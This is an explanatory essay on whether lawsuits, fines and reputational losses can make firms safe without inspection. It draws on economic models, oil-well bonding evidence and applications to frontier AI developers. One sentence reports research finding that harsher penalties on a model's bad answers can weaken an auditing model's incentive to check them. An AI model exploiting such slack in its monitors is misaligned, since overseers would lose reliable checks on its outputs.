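# Can liability, fines and lost reputation make firms safe without inspection?

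## What does it mean to rely on the cost of failure instead of inspection?

A government can try to keep a chemical plant from exploding by sending safety inspectors, who test the pressure valves, read the maintenance log and order the owner to fix whatever is wrong. The owner then buys good valves because an inspector may turn up next week. The government can instead send nobody and make the owner pay for every death, injury and broken window if the plant explodes. In that case the owner buys good valves, if at all, because an explosion would cost more than the valves do.

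The second owner is disciplined by the cost of failure: lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. The hope is that a firm facing large enough losses will find its own dangers without being inspected. A firm usually knows its plant better than an official does, and a state that never inspects has no inspectors to hire, train or keep honest. But this approach is rarely used alone. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that regulation and lawsuits operate together in many risky fields, including civil aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production. The uninspected plant is therefore partly a thought experiment, and much of the argument is about what would happen if a government removed its inspectors or never appointed any.

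### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers and economists distinguish between ex ante control, which comes before harm occurs, and ex post control, which comes afterwards. Rules, licences and inspections are ex ante, including a rule that every plant must have two relief valves. Damages and penalties are ex post, as when a court orders a firm to compensate its neighbours.

Inspection here means any check of how a firm works that is made before harm occurs, whether by a state agency, a hired auditor, an insurer or anyone else. An audit is an inspection in which an outside party measures the firm against a stated standard, as when a certification company compares a factory's welds with a published code. This broad definition matters because a firm can be inspected without the state's involvement, as when an insurer sends an engineer to examine a plant before agreeing to cover it.

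The central idea on the ex post side is liability, a legal duty to pay the people one has harmed. Most liability comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. There are two main standards of liability.

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care. An operator pays for an explosion if it ignored a leaking valve for months, but not if it maintained everything properly. Negligence is the default in the United States, where everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts decide what was reasonable partly by looking at whether the firm broke a safety statute and whether it followed the customs of its industry.

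Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A company that stores explosives in a town pays for the damage if they go off, even if it stored them with great care. Courts apply this standard to a short list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, including keeping wild animals, and are reluctant to add to it.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish and deter. For example, a jury might award a burned worker $2 million for the injuries and another $5 million because the managers knew about the leak and hid it. A fine is money that goes to the state, such as the sum a hotel owes for opening without sprinklers. A reputational penalty, which requires no court or agency, is the value a firm loses because customers, lenders, investors or staff deal with it on worse terms. An airline suffers one if it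 has to cut its fares after a crash because passengers have started booking elsewhere.

A negligence rule requires someone to find out how careful the firm was, but unlike inspection, this happens only after an accident and only at the plant that had one. After an explosion, for example, the victims' lawyers demand the maintenance log and question the foreman. Strict liability requires even less investigation, because the court must determine who caused the harm and how large it was, but not how well the plant was maintained.

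### What sets off the penalty

The division into before and after is a little too coarse. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three moments at which the law can step in. It can prevent an act, by refusing to license a nuclear plant or fencing off a reservoir. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers even if it never catches fire. Or it can wait for harm and make the responsible party pay.

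The sprinkler fine and the damages after a fire require very different things of a government, though both make a firm pay for carelessness and people often group them together.

Damages after a hotel fire are a penalty triggered by harm, and no inspector has to discover the fire because the guests, the neighbours and the fire brigade already know about it. In ordinary accidents, Shavell argues, the victim also knows or can easily learn who was responsible (the driver of the other car, the builder whose crane dropped its load), and the prospect of collecting damages gives the victim a reason to come forward. The state therefore gets this information without paying inspectors to find it.

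The sprinkler fine is a conduct-triggered penalty. It applies to the corner-cutting itself, so somebody has to detect it, but on most days a hotel without sprinklers looks much like one with them. Detection is even harder at more dangerous businesses. Members of the public can't walk into a nuclear power plant, a drug factory or a restaurant kitchen, and most wouldn't recognise a hazard there if they could. Shavell gives this as the reason public agencies, rather than private citizens, enforce safety rules.

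A legislature can use heavier fines to get by with fewer inspectors, but not with none. Suppose fire extinguishers for a building cost $1,000. Shavell points out that a certain fine of more than $1,000 will persuade the owner to install them. If inspectors reach only one building in ten, the fine has to exceed $10,000 to have the same effect. If they reach one in a thousand, it has to exceed $1 million. In general, an owner who cares only about money will comply when the fine is larger than *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of the precaution and *p* is the chance of detection. With no detection, *p* is zero and no fine is large enough.

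The state could find out about missing fire extinguishers without routine inspections in two ways, but neither helps much. An employee might report them, perhaps for a reward, but the state would then have to verify the report, which for most hazards means sending someone to look. The state could also wait for a fire and fine the firm if the building turned out to have no extinguishers. That would work without inspectors, but the fine would then be an extra charge for having a fire, and so a harm-triggered penalty.

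Another advantage of penalties triggered by harm is that they generate far fewer cases, because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody. Drivers take bad turns and householders leave ice on the pavement, usually without consequence. Shavell suggests that a legal system that tried to judge every such lapse would face at least a thousand times as many cases as the courts now hear in tort. The number is a guess, in a discussion he calls frankly conjectural, but it is hard to dispute that there would be many more cases.

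A penalty's name doesn't show whether it is triggered by harm. A fine can be harm-triggered, as when an oil company owes a set amount for each barrel it spills. A lawsuit can come before any harm, when a neighbour asks a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something dangerous. Injunctions mostly concern dangers that ordinary people can recognise, such as vicious dogs and foul smells, rather than hidden ones, such as a corroded valve inside a locked building. Punitive damages need harm to start the case, but their size depends on conduct that comes out during it. A firm can lose its reputation with or without causing harm. Passengers may desert an airline because one of its aircraft crashed, or because a newspaper reporter, doing an inspector's job, found that its mechanics were skipping checks.

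Not every harm is as obvious as a fire. Diners may never trace a bout of food poisoning to the kitchen that caused it, and a cancer that appears decades after a radiation leak has many other possible causes. In a newer example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. A penalty triggered by harm loses its appeal in such cases because someone must search for the harm or whoever caused it.

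### Three different claims

Someone who proposes to rely on the cost of failure may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that if the bill for an accident is large and certain enough, a government can do without inspection entirely and firms will be no less safe. Something close to this is already true for much of everyday life. For example, no official checks whether householders have cleared their ice. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability should be the main way to control the risk of typical accidents, but that the law should directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment in important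 ways. The claim that liability can replace inspection is controversial only for hazards of that sort.

A more modest claim is that the cost of failure reduces the need for inspection, so a government can inspect less often, or inspect fewer things, and keep the same level of safety. Some theory supports this. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, observed that economists had generally treated liability and regulation as substitutes. Their model showed that under uncertainty, negligence liability alone leads to inefficient results, which a safety rule can correct. When both are in place, the best rule is less demanding than it would be without liability. This is not quite a case for fewer inspectors, though, because somebody still has to check that firms meet the less demanding rule.

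The third claim is that the cost of failure works only alongside inspection. On this view, lawsuits make firms safer when someone is also checking them, but no increase in damages would justify ending inspection. van der Merwe and colleagues come close to this view for AI. They regard liability as a complement to regulation but an inadequate substitute for it, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. One of their reasons is that each tool strengthens the other. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so a firm that breaks one is more likely to lose a lawsuit, and the prospect of paying damages gives it another reason to comply.

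They do not hold the view in its purest form. They would use liability as a stopgap where regulation does not yet exist, which implies that it does some good on its own. They also think liability is especially useful where regulators have trouble detecting violations, which sounds much like reduction. The three claims overlap in practice, so it helps to ask how much inspection the author of a given argument would give up.

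In the formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Either can be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one. This result counts against replacing inspection with liability as a general rule, but it doesn't establish how much inspection a particular industry needs. Shavell also assumes the weaknesses of each tool rather than measuring them.

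Experience is also hard to interpret. If an industry with both inspectors and lawsuits is safe, that doesn't show that lawsuits could replace inspectors, because the inspectors are still there. A disaster at a firm that faced enormous damages is evidence against relying on lawsuits alone, but if inspectors had been visiting the firm for years, it is also evidence against inspection. Inspectors miss things, and the firms they oversee sometimes gain influence over them, so a fair comparison would look at how both lawsuits and inspection work in practice.

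### Why the question arises for AI

Outsiders can't easily see inside frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law that relies on these companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Mandatory audits are disputed. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them, starting in 2028. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The trade association NetChoice had objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. But two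 leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

The Illinois law also carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Conduct triggers these fines, so the state attorney general can seek them without waiting for a catastrophe. But the attorney general must first learn of a violation, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the auditors' unredacted reports.

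## Why would a firm that must pay for accidents choose to be safe?

In the economic case for liability, safety is something a firm buys. Each extra dollar spent on valves, training or maintenance makes an accident a little less likely, which lowers the damages the firm can expect to pay. To minimize its costs, the firm spends until another dollar on safety would save less than a dollar in expected damages. If damages equal the whole harm, that level of spending is also best for society.

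Take an invented chemical plant where an explosion would do $1 billion of harm. The owner can choose between three levels of care.

| Care | Yearly cost of care | Yearly chance of explosion | Expected harm per year | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Moderate | $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| High | $12 million | 0.2% | $2 million | $14 million |

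Expected harm is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens, or what explosions would cost per year on average over a very long period. High care has the lowest total, so it is the best choice for the owner and the neighbours taken together. If strict liability applies and the owner is certain to pay the full $1 billion if the plant explodes, the last column is also the owner's yearly cost, and the owner picks high care because it is cheapest.

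This works without anyone outside the plant knowing the figures in the table. An official writing a safety rule would need all of them, but a court needs only the size of the harm, which it can measure after the explosion.

But high care saves the owner only $1 million a year compared with moderate care, so the choice depends heavily on what the owner expects to pay. A firm's effective exposure is what it can expect to pay if an accident happens, after allowing for its chance of escaping payment, the limit of its assets and any delay in payment. If that exposure is *E* million dollars, the owner's expected yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are 0.02*E* for no care, 5 + 0.01*E* for moderate care and 12 + 0.002*E* for high care. No care is cheapest when exposure is below $500 million, moderate care is cheapest from there to $875 million, and high care is cheapest above that. An owner who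 expects to pay $800 million faces what most people would call heavy liability but still chooses only moderate care, which is too little, and one who expects to pay $400 million takes no care.

The economist Steven Shavell developed much of this theory. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) covers the general case, in which a firm can vary its spending on care by the dollar. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. Under strict liability the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is also the total cost to society. At the minimum, the last dollar of care lowers expected harm by one dollar. The argument assumes that the firm considers only its average costs and gives no extra weight to the small chance of a ruinous one.

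A negligence rule can produce the same level of care. Suppose courts decide that a reasonable owner would take high care. An owner who does so spends $12 million a year and owes nothing after an explosion, while an owner who does less pays for all the harm. Because high care removes all liability, the owner in the example chooses it at any effective exposure above $700 million, compared with $875 million under strict liability. But courts then have to estimate the figures in the table to work out the right level of care.

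### The advantages claimed over inspection

In ordinary cases, liability leaves safety decisions to the people who know the most about the danger. Shavell asks how much a regulator could know about the chance that a particular tree in his backyard will damage a neighbour's garage. Similarly, a plant manager may know that a pump has been making a strange noise. An inspector who asks about the pump may get a reassuring answer, because an honest one could lead to an expensive repair order. Without an inspector, a firm that must pay for any explosion gains nothing by fooling itself. This argument assumes that the firm understands its own risks, which is more plausible for a noisy pump than for a kind of accident that has never happened.

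Liability also needs fewer investigations than regulation. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) isolates this advantage by assuming that courts and inspectors are equally accurate and that each spends $500 to find out whether a restaurant has sprinklers. The sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth buying.

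If inspectors check every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, an owner without sprinklers can expect to pay $4,000 in damages, so the owner spends $2,000 to install them. Fires then break out at only 1% of restaurants, and the courts investigate only those, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

Random inspections only narrow this gap. If the fine for missing sprinklers is $100,000, inspectors have to visit just 2% of restaurants to make owners comply, at an average cost of $10. They can't go down to 1%, the share that the courts investigate, because the expected fine would then be only $1,000 and owners would ignore it. A negligence rule works at 1% because skipping the sprinklers raises an owner's chance of a court case to 4%, whereas it doesn't change the chance of a random inspection.

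The advantage over random inspection is small enough to disappear if lawsuits cost more than inspections, and they probably do. According to estimates that Shavell cites in the 2008 article, the liability system costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that victims receive. Suppose that a court case costs $5,000 and an inspection $500, and that every fire leads to a case. A negligence rule then costs an average of $50 per restaurant, compared with $500 for inspecting every restaurant and $10 for random inspection. However, random inspection is this cheap only because the fine is so large. A legislature might hesitate to fine a restaurant $100,000 when nobody has been hurt. If it set the fine at $10,000, inspectors would have to visit one restaurant in five, at an average cost of $100 per restaurant.

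A third advantage, unique to strict liability, is that it discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how much people do something from how carefully they do it. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for these accidents, so they have no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability they do pay, so they drive only when the trip is worth the added risk. Likewise, taxi firms that have to pay for every accident raise their fares to cover the cost, and people take fewer taxis.

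At the chemical plant, high care still leaves $2 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the plant earns $13 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the owner spends $12 million on care, keeps $1 million and stays open, although the plant costs society $14 million. Under strict liability, the owner faces the whole $14 million and closes the plant. Shavell notes in the 2008 article that negligence has the same weakness wherever courts would find it hard to set a standard, and gives research and development as an example. A court may be able to judge whether a company tested a product properly, but it would struggle to say how much research the company should have done.

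Strict liability has a corresponding weakness when victims can also reduce the risk. Pedestrians who know they will receive full compensation have less reason to avoid dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the care each side took and the harm done can lead both drivers and pedestrians to the right amount of activity. This weakness matters less for an industrial explosion, which the neighbours can do little to prevent.

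### Fines and the chance of detection

A government can try to get the same results with fines. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as weighing the gain from breaking the law against the chance and size of the punishment. If catching offenders cost nothing, the right fine would equal the harm the offence did to others. If the authorities miss some offences, the fine has to be larger, and the usual rule is to divide the harm by the chance of detection (FindLaw, entry on law enforcement). If an illegal discharge from a factory does $1 million of harm and the authorities catch one discharge in four, the fine should be $4 million, so that the factory pays $1 million per discharge on average.

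This rule differs from the one for missing sprinklers, where the fine only had to equal the cost of the precaution divided by the chance of detection. That smaller fine is enough when the state knows the precaution is worth taking. A fine based on harm lets the firm decide whether to take the precaution. A factory that would lose $3 million by stopping the discharge will keep discharging and pay the fine, which is efficient if the harm really is only $1 million.

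Courts can adjust damages in the same way. If the chemical plant's owner escapes payment after half of all explosions, it pays an average of $500 million per explosion. Damages of $2 billion would raise that average back to $1 billion, but only if the owner had that much to pay.

Becker's reasoning implies that if offenders are indifferent to risk or dislike it, a government can save money by catching hardly anyone and punishing those few very severely. Becker also explains why this might fail. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is too harsh, and US data on seven serious crimes suggested that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Those crimes included burglary and car theft, so the data are weak evidence about how a chemical company would respond.

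Higher penalties may also lead to less inspection. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule, another decides whether to inspect, and each tries to outguess the other. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a version in which the offender gains *g* from an offence and pays a penalty *p* if caught. The inspector spends *k* on each inspection and earns *r* for each offence it catches. If offending were rare, inspecting would waste money, but if nobody inspected, everyone would offend. The only stable outcome is for both players to act at random, with the inspector inspecting at a rate of *g*/*p* and the offender offending at a rate of *k*/*r*.

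The size of the penalty affects only the inspection rate. If a legislature makes the penalty five times larger, inspectors do a fifth as many inspections, and the rate of offending stays the same.

Rauhut and Junker tested this with 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Some players could steal money from each other, and others could pay to check on them. When the penalty for theft rose from 6 points to 25, the model predicted that inspection would fall from 83% to 20% and that theft would stay at 50%. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and partly for that reason the higher penalty also reduced theft.

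The prediction depends on the inspector's reward staying the same when the penalty rises. If inspectors kept a share of each fine, a bigger fine would give them more reason to inspect, and offending would fall. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI training, where harsher penalties for a model's bad answers can weaken an auditing model's incentive to check them. For governments, the lesson applies mostly to conduct-triggered fines. A legislature that raises these fines and then cuts the inspection budget because firms seem to be behaving may lose much of what it gained. Damages for an explosion don't have this problem, because explosions are noticed without inspection.

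### Why use both?

Shavell uses four points to choose between liability and regulation: knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and running costs. Liability suits the falling tree on all four. The owner knows the tree, can probably pay for a garage, and can't easily deny where the tree came from. Legal costs arise only if it falls.

With other risks, a firm may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell points out that a hotel fire or a dam collapse can do more damage than the owner could pay for. Cancer patients may have nobody to sue, because the disease is hard to trace to its cause. Officials also sometimes know as much about a risk as firms do, or more. Anyone can see that it is dangerous to drive explosives through a tunnel, and a health agency may understand the effects of a chemical better than the company that makes it.

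The cost of suing can also keep liability from making a firm safe. In an example from the 2008 article, a firm could prevent a certain harm by spending one hundredth of what the harm would cost, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. No victim sues, so the firm has no reason to spend the money. If victims could credibly threaten to sue, the firm would prevent the harm and nobody would have to go to court.

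In Shavell's model of joint use, firms differ in how much harm they might do. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range, so it must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average firm, so less dangerous firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Under liability, firms with more harm to pay for take more care, up to the limit of their assets. But firms take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full.

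When a firm faces both liability and a safety standard, the standard sets a minimum for firms that liability would leave too careless, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed that minimum. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 across firms, and the best standard without liability requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table compares three cases.

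| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool if only one is used | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

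Using both tools is best in the first two cases. In the third, liability is too weak to push any firm above the standard, so it adds nothing. Liability alone is best only if victims are certain to sue and every firm can pay in full.

In the second case, liability beats a uniform rule even though firms have a 35% chance of escaping a lawsuit and some couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. This supports the claim that the cost of failure can reduce the need for regulation, but gives less support to the claim that liability can replace it, since the best policy includes a standard even when the chance of a lawsuit is 90%.

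These results depend on firms knowing their own risks. Shavell also considers a danger that all firms share but only the regulator understands. If the danger is greater than firms believe, the regulator should raise the standard, and in the example with $80,000 of assets it rises from $70 to $81. If the danger is smaller than they believe, firms already take more than enough care and no standard is needed. The model also leaves out the cost of running either system. In the model, every firm obeys the standard and the government pays nothing to check, which makes regulation look better than it would if inspectors had to visit thousands of plants.

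### What if courts make mistakes?

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives a different reason to check firms in advance. Even if every firm can pay and every victim sues, courts may punish firms that did nothing wrong, which can discourage useful activity.

One of their examples is a nuclear plant, which may stand on an earthquake-prone site or a safer one. Extra precautions are worth the money only on the earthquake-prone site. After an accident, a court can see whether the operator took the precautions, but it may wrongly decide that a plant on a safe site needed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant on a safe site has a 1% chance of an accident each year, that courts make this mistake in one accident out of five, and that damages are $1 billion. The operator then faces an expected cost of $2 million a year for leaving out precautions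 the plant never needed, so some operators will decide not to build.

Society loses from that decision only if the plant would have been worth having. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that if firms receive the full benefit of what they do, strict liability with damages equal to the harm gives the right result without a regulator. Courts don't have to judge whether a firm was careful, and a plant that can't cover the harm it causes should not operate. The problem arises when the public gains more than the firm does. A drug company may earn less from a new medicine than the medicine is worth to patients. Hiring can also benefit the public more than the firm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer estimate that if a firm replaces $20,000 of someone's unemployment benefits with wages, the public gains about $5,000 from lower taxes, none of which goes to the firm.

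A regulator can help by judging whether a design is safe before it is built, and by limiting the later liability of firms whose designs pass. Regulators make mistakes too, so the benefit depends on how well they can tell safe designs from unsafe ones.

Court errors also make it risky to replace inspectors with very high damages. If courts were always right, careful firms would never pay damages for negligence, so a government could set those damages far above the harm without hurting them. But when courts wrongly find careful firms negligent, those firms pay some of the extra damages. They may respond by spending too much on precautions or by leaving the business.

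Researchers disagree about how far a regulator's approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would give complete protection where an activity is so valuable that society is better off with it even when firms neglect their precautions. They think this may be true of some medicines, but not of cars or aircraft. For less valuable activities, they would let victims sue but reduce the damages. In the 2012 paper, Shavell argues that meeting a regulator's standard should not protect a firm from a negligence suit, because courts look at few firms and can examine each one closely, whereas a fire inspector with thousands of restaurants to visit can check only a few things at each. But Shavell assumes in his model that courts never make mistakes, and the risk of such mistakes is the reason Schwartzstein and Shleifer want to protect firms.

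## What if the harm is larger than the firm can pay for?

If a court orders a firm that owns $300 million to pay $1 billion, it can't collect the full amount. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Even a large, reputable firm can be judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that spoiled food, an oil spill or a drug with bad side effects could use up everything a large company owns.

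Suppose a firm worth $300 million owns the chemical plant, where an explosion would do $1 billion of harm. The most the firm can lose in an explosion is $300 million, even if the court awards more. With no care, the chance of an explosion is 2% a year, so the firm can expect to lose $6 million a year. Moderate care costs $5 million a year and halves the chance, which brings the firm's total for care and expected losses to $8 million. With high care, which costs $12 million, the total is $12.6 million. The firm therefore takes no care. Its neighbours face $20 million of expected harm a year and can expect to recover only $6 million of it.

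Raising damages beyond what a firm can pay does not deter it any further. If $300 million is enough to bankrupt the firm, it has no more to fear from an award of $10 billion than from one of $1 billion. Punitive damages therefore add deterrence only for firms that could pay the extra amount.

The firm may also keep open a plant that should close, such as one that earns $13 million a year before safety costs but costs society $14 million even with high care. The $300 million firm spends nothing on safety and expects to lose $6 million a year, so it still expects to make $7 million. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

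A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 loss. If that person bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### Negligence near the point of bankruptcy

A shortage of assets can reduce the incentive to take care by less under negligence than under strict liability. The table gives the plant owner's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, assuming that courts correctly treat high care as the reasonable standard. An owner who takes less than high care faces the same cost under both rules.

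| Owner's assets | No care | Moderate care | High care under strict liability | High care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 6 | 8 | 12.6 | 12 |
| $800 million | 16 | 13 | 13.6 | 12 |
| $1 billion | 20 | 15 | 14 | 12 |

Under strict liability, an owner with $800 million chooses moderate care, at $13 million. As Shavell points out, the same owner chooses high care under negligence, at $12 million, because high care then removes its liability instead of only making a payout less likely.

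Negligence has this advantage only for owners with assets between $700 million, the threshold for high care under negligence, and $875 million, the threshold under strict liability. The advantage also depends on accurate courts. If a court would mistake moderate care for high care more than one time in eight, the owner with $800 million would go back to moderate care.

Not all theorists agree that negligence does better. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, the firm would lose its money anyway, so part of what it spends on safety comes out of what the victims would have received. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, replies that this matters less when accidents are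 unlikely. At the chemical plant, with a 1% chance of an explosion, a dollar of care still costs the owner about 99 cents.

### When both outcomes would ruin the firm

Some precautions make an accident smaller rather than less likely, and a judgment-proof firm may have no reason to take them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a new model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would lose all its assets in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release.

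Under negligence, a jury might accept the safer release as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, and the developer would then owe nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer's lawyers could then tell its executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. They couldn't make that argument under strict liability.

Suppose the developer is worth $900 billion. Even if a court were certain to excuse the safer release, choosing it would save the developer only 1% of that, or $9 billion. The developer would still choose the riskier release if it earned $10 billion more.

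Ramakrishnan gives a second example, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety programmes.

| Cost of programme | Remaining risk | Programme plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
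| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The $200 million programme is clearly best for society, but under strict liability the developer picks the cheapest. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the two better ones, depending on how closely courts' standard of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. The figures only partly support this. If courts accept the $50 million programme as reasonable, the developer adopts it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. If courts insist on the $200 million programme, the developer sticks with the cheapest, so the stricter standard leads to less safety. The best programme would be worth buying only if the developer had assets of more than $30 billion.

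Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the better liability rule for AI, though other scholars dispute this. He doesn't think it solves the problem, however, and concludes that developers also need regulation before harm occurs.

One of his reasons is that the threat of ruin can make a firm more reckless, which financial economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion learns that its model has done $15 billion of harm, and the trial is two years away. A safe new product would earn $1 billion in that time, too little to save the company, so its owners would end up with nothing. A rushed product has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of causing another disaster. If it succeeds, the owners pay the damages and keep $5 billion. If it fails, they end up with nothing, as they would have with the safe product.

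Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would weaken the temptation, since the developer might win the first case and wouldn't want the jury to hear about new recklessness. He doesn't think the prospect of a government bailout would remove it, because executives would still expect to lose much of their money and standing if the company became insolvent. These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives. There is better evidence for the simpler claim that firms take less care when they can leave others to pay for the harm, and much of it comes from studies of remedies governments have tried.

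### Bonds

A government can ask for some of the money in advance, as a bond. The firm deposits a sum, or an insurer guarantees it, and the state can use it if the firm causes damage and can't pay. Oil and gas wells are an obvious case for a bond. When a well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater or leak methane. If the operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves an orphan well, which the state may have to plug.

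In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all its oil and gas producers to post bonds. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure what happens when firms can escape less of their liability through bankruptcy. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state assigned the renewal months, so for a year Boomhower could compare the output of similar firms with and without bonds in the same month.

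Many small firms left the industry. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28.3% closed in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output at the smaller four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% as they became bonded, but licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

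After the rule, firms going out of business left about 2.5 orphan wells for every 100 leases they operated, down from about 8. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), this drop came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

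The blowout figure is the least certain of these because it compares statewide totals before and after the law, and other changes at the same time might have contributed to the fall. Boomhower checked for this by comparing Texas with Louisiana, which reduced the estimated fall to 51%. Texas's other rule changes for drillers in those years were mostly procedural.

This is strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real, since the firms with the least to lose changed the most. It is weaker evidence that firms can be made safe without inspection, because the law added a new check before harm occurred. Insurers reviewed each driller's finances and safety record before pricing its bond. The state regulator also kept policing the wells.

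The bonds did not end the problem. They covered only one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to a Pulitzer Center (2021) investigation, and in New Mexico they would have covered 18% of the cost of plugging the state's orphan wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and about 159,000 other inactive wells that could join them if their operators fail. At least eight orphan wells in West Texas blew out between late 2024 and May 2025, and one of them leaked for more than two months, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* used state data to estimate that plugging and cleaning up ageing wells would cost $151.3 billion if governments had to do it.

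Larger bonds would close some of this gap, but they are expensive. A firm that can't get an insurer to guarantee its bond has to deposit cash. If the chemical plant's owner had to deposit the full $1 billion, and could have earned 10% a year on the money elsewhere, the bond would cost $100 million a year. The expected harm from the plant is only $20 million a year, even if the owner takes no care. Full bonds make more sense for wells, because every well needs plugging eventually and the cost is fairly predictable. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the cost at $20,000 to $180,000 for a typical well.

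### Parent companies, buyers and lenders

A company's shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested in it. This protection, called limited liability, also covers a company that owns a subsidiary. A chemical group worth $10 billion can put its most dangerous plant in a subsidiary worth $300 million, and the subsidiary's neighbours may then have no claim on the other $9.7 billion.

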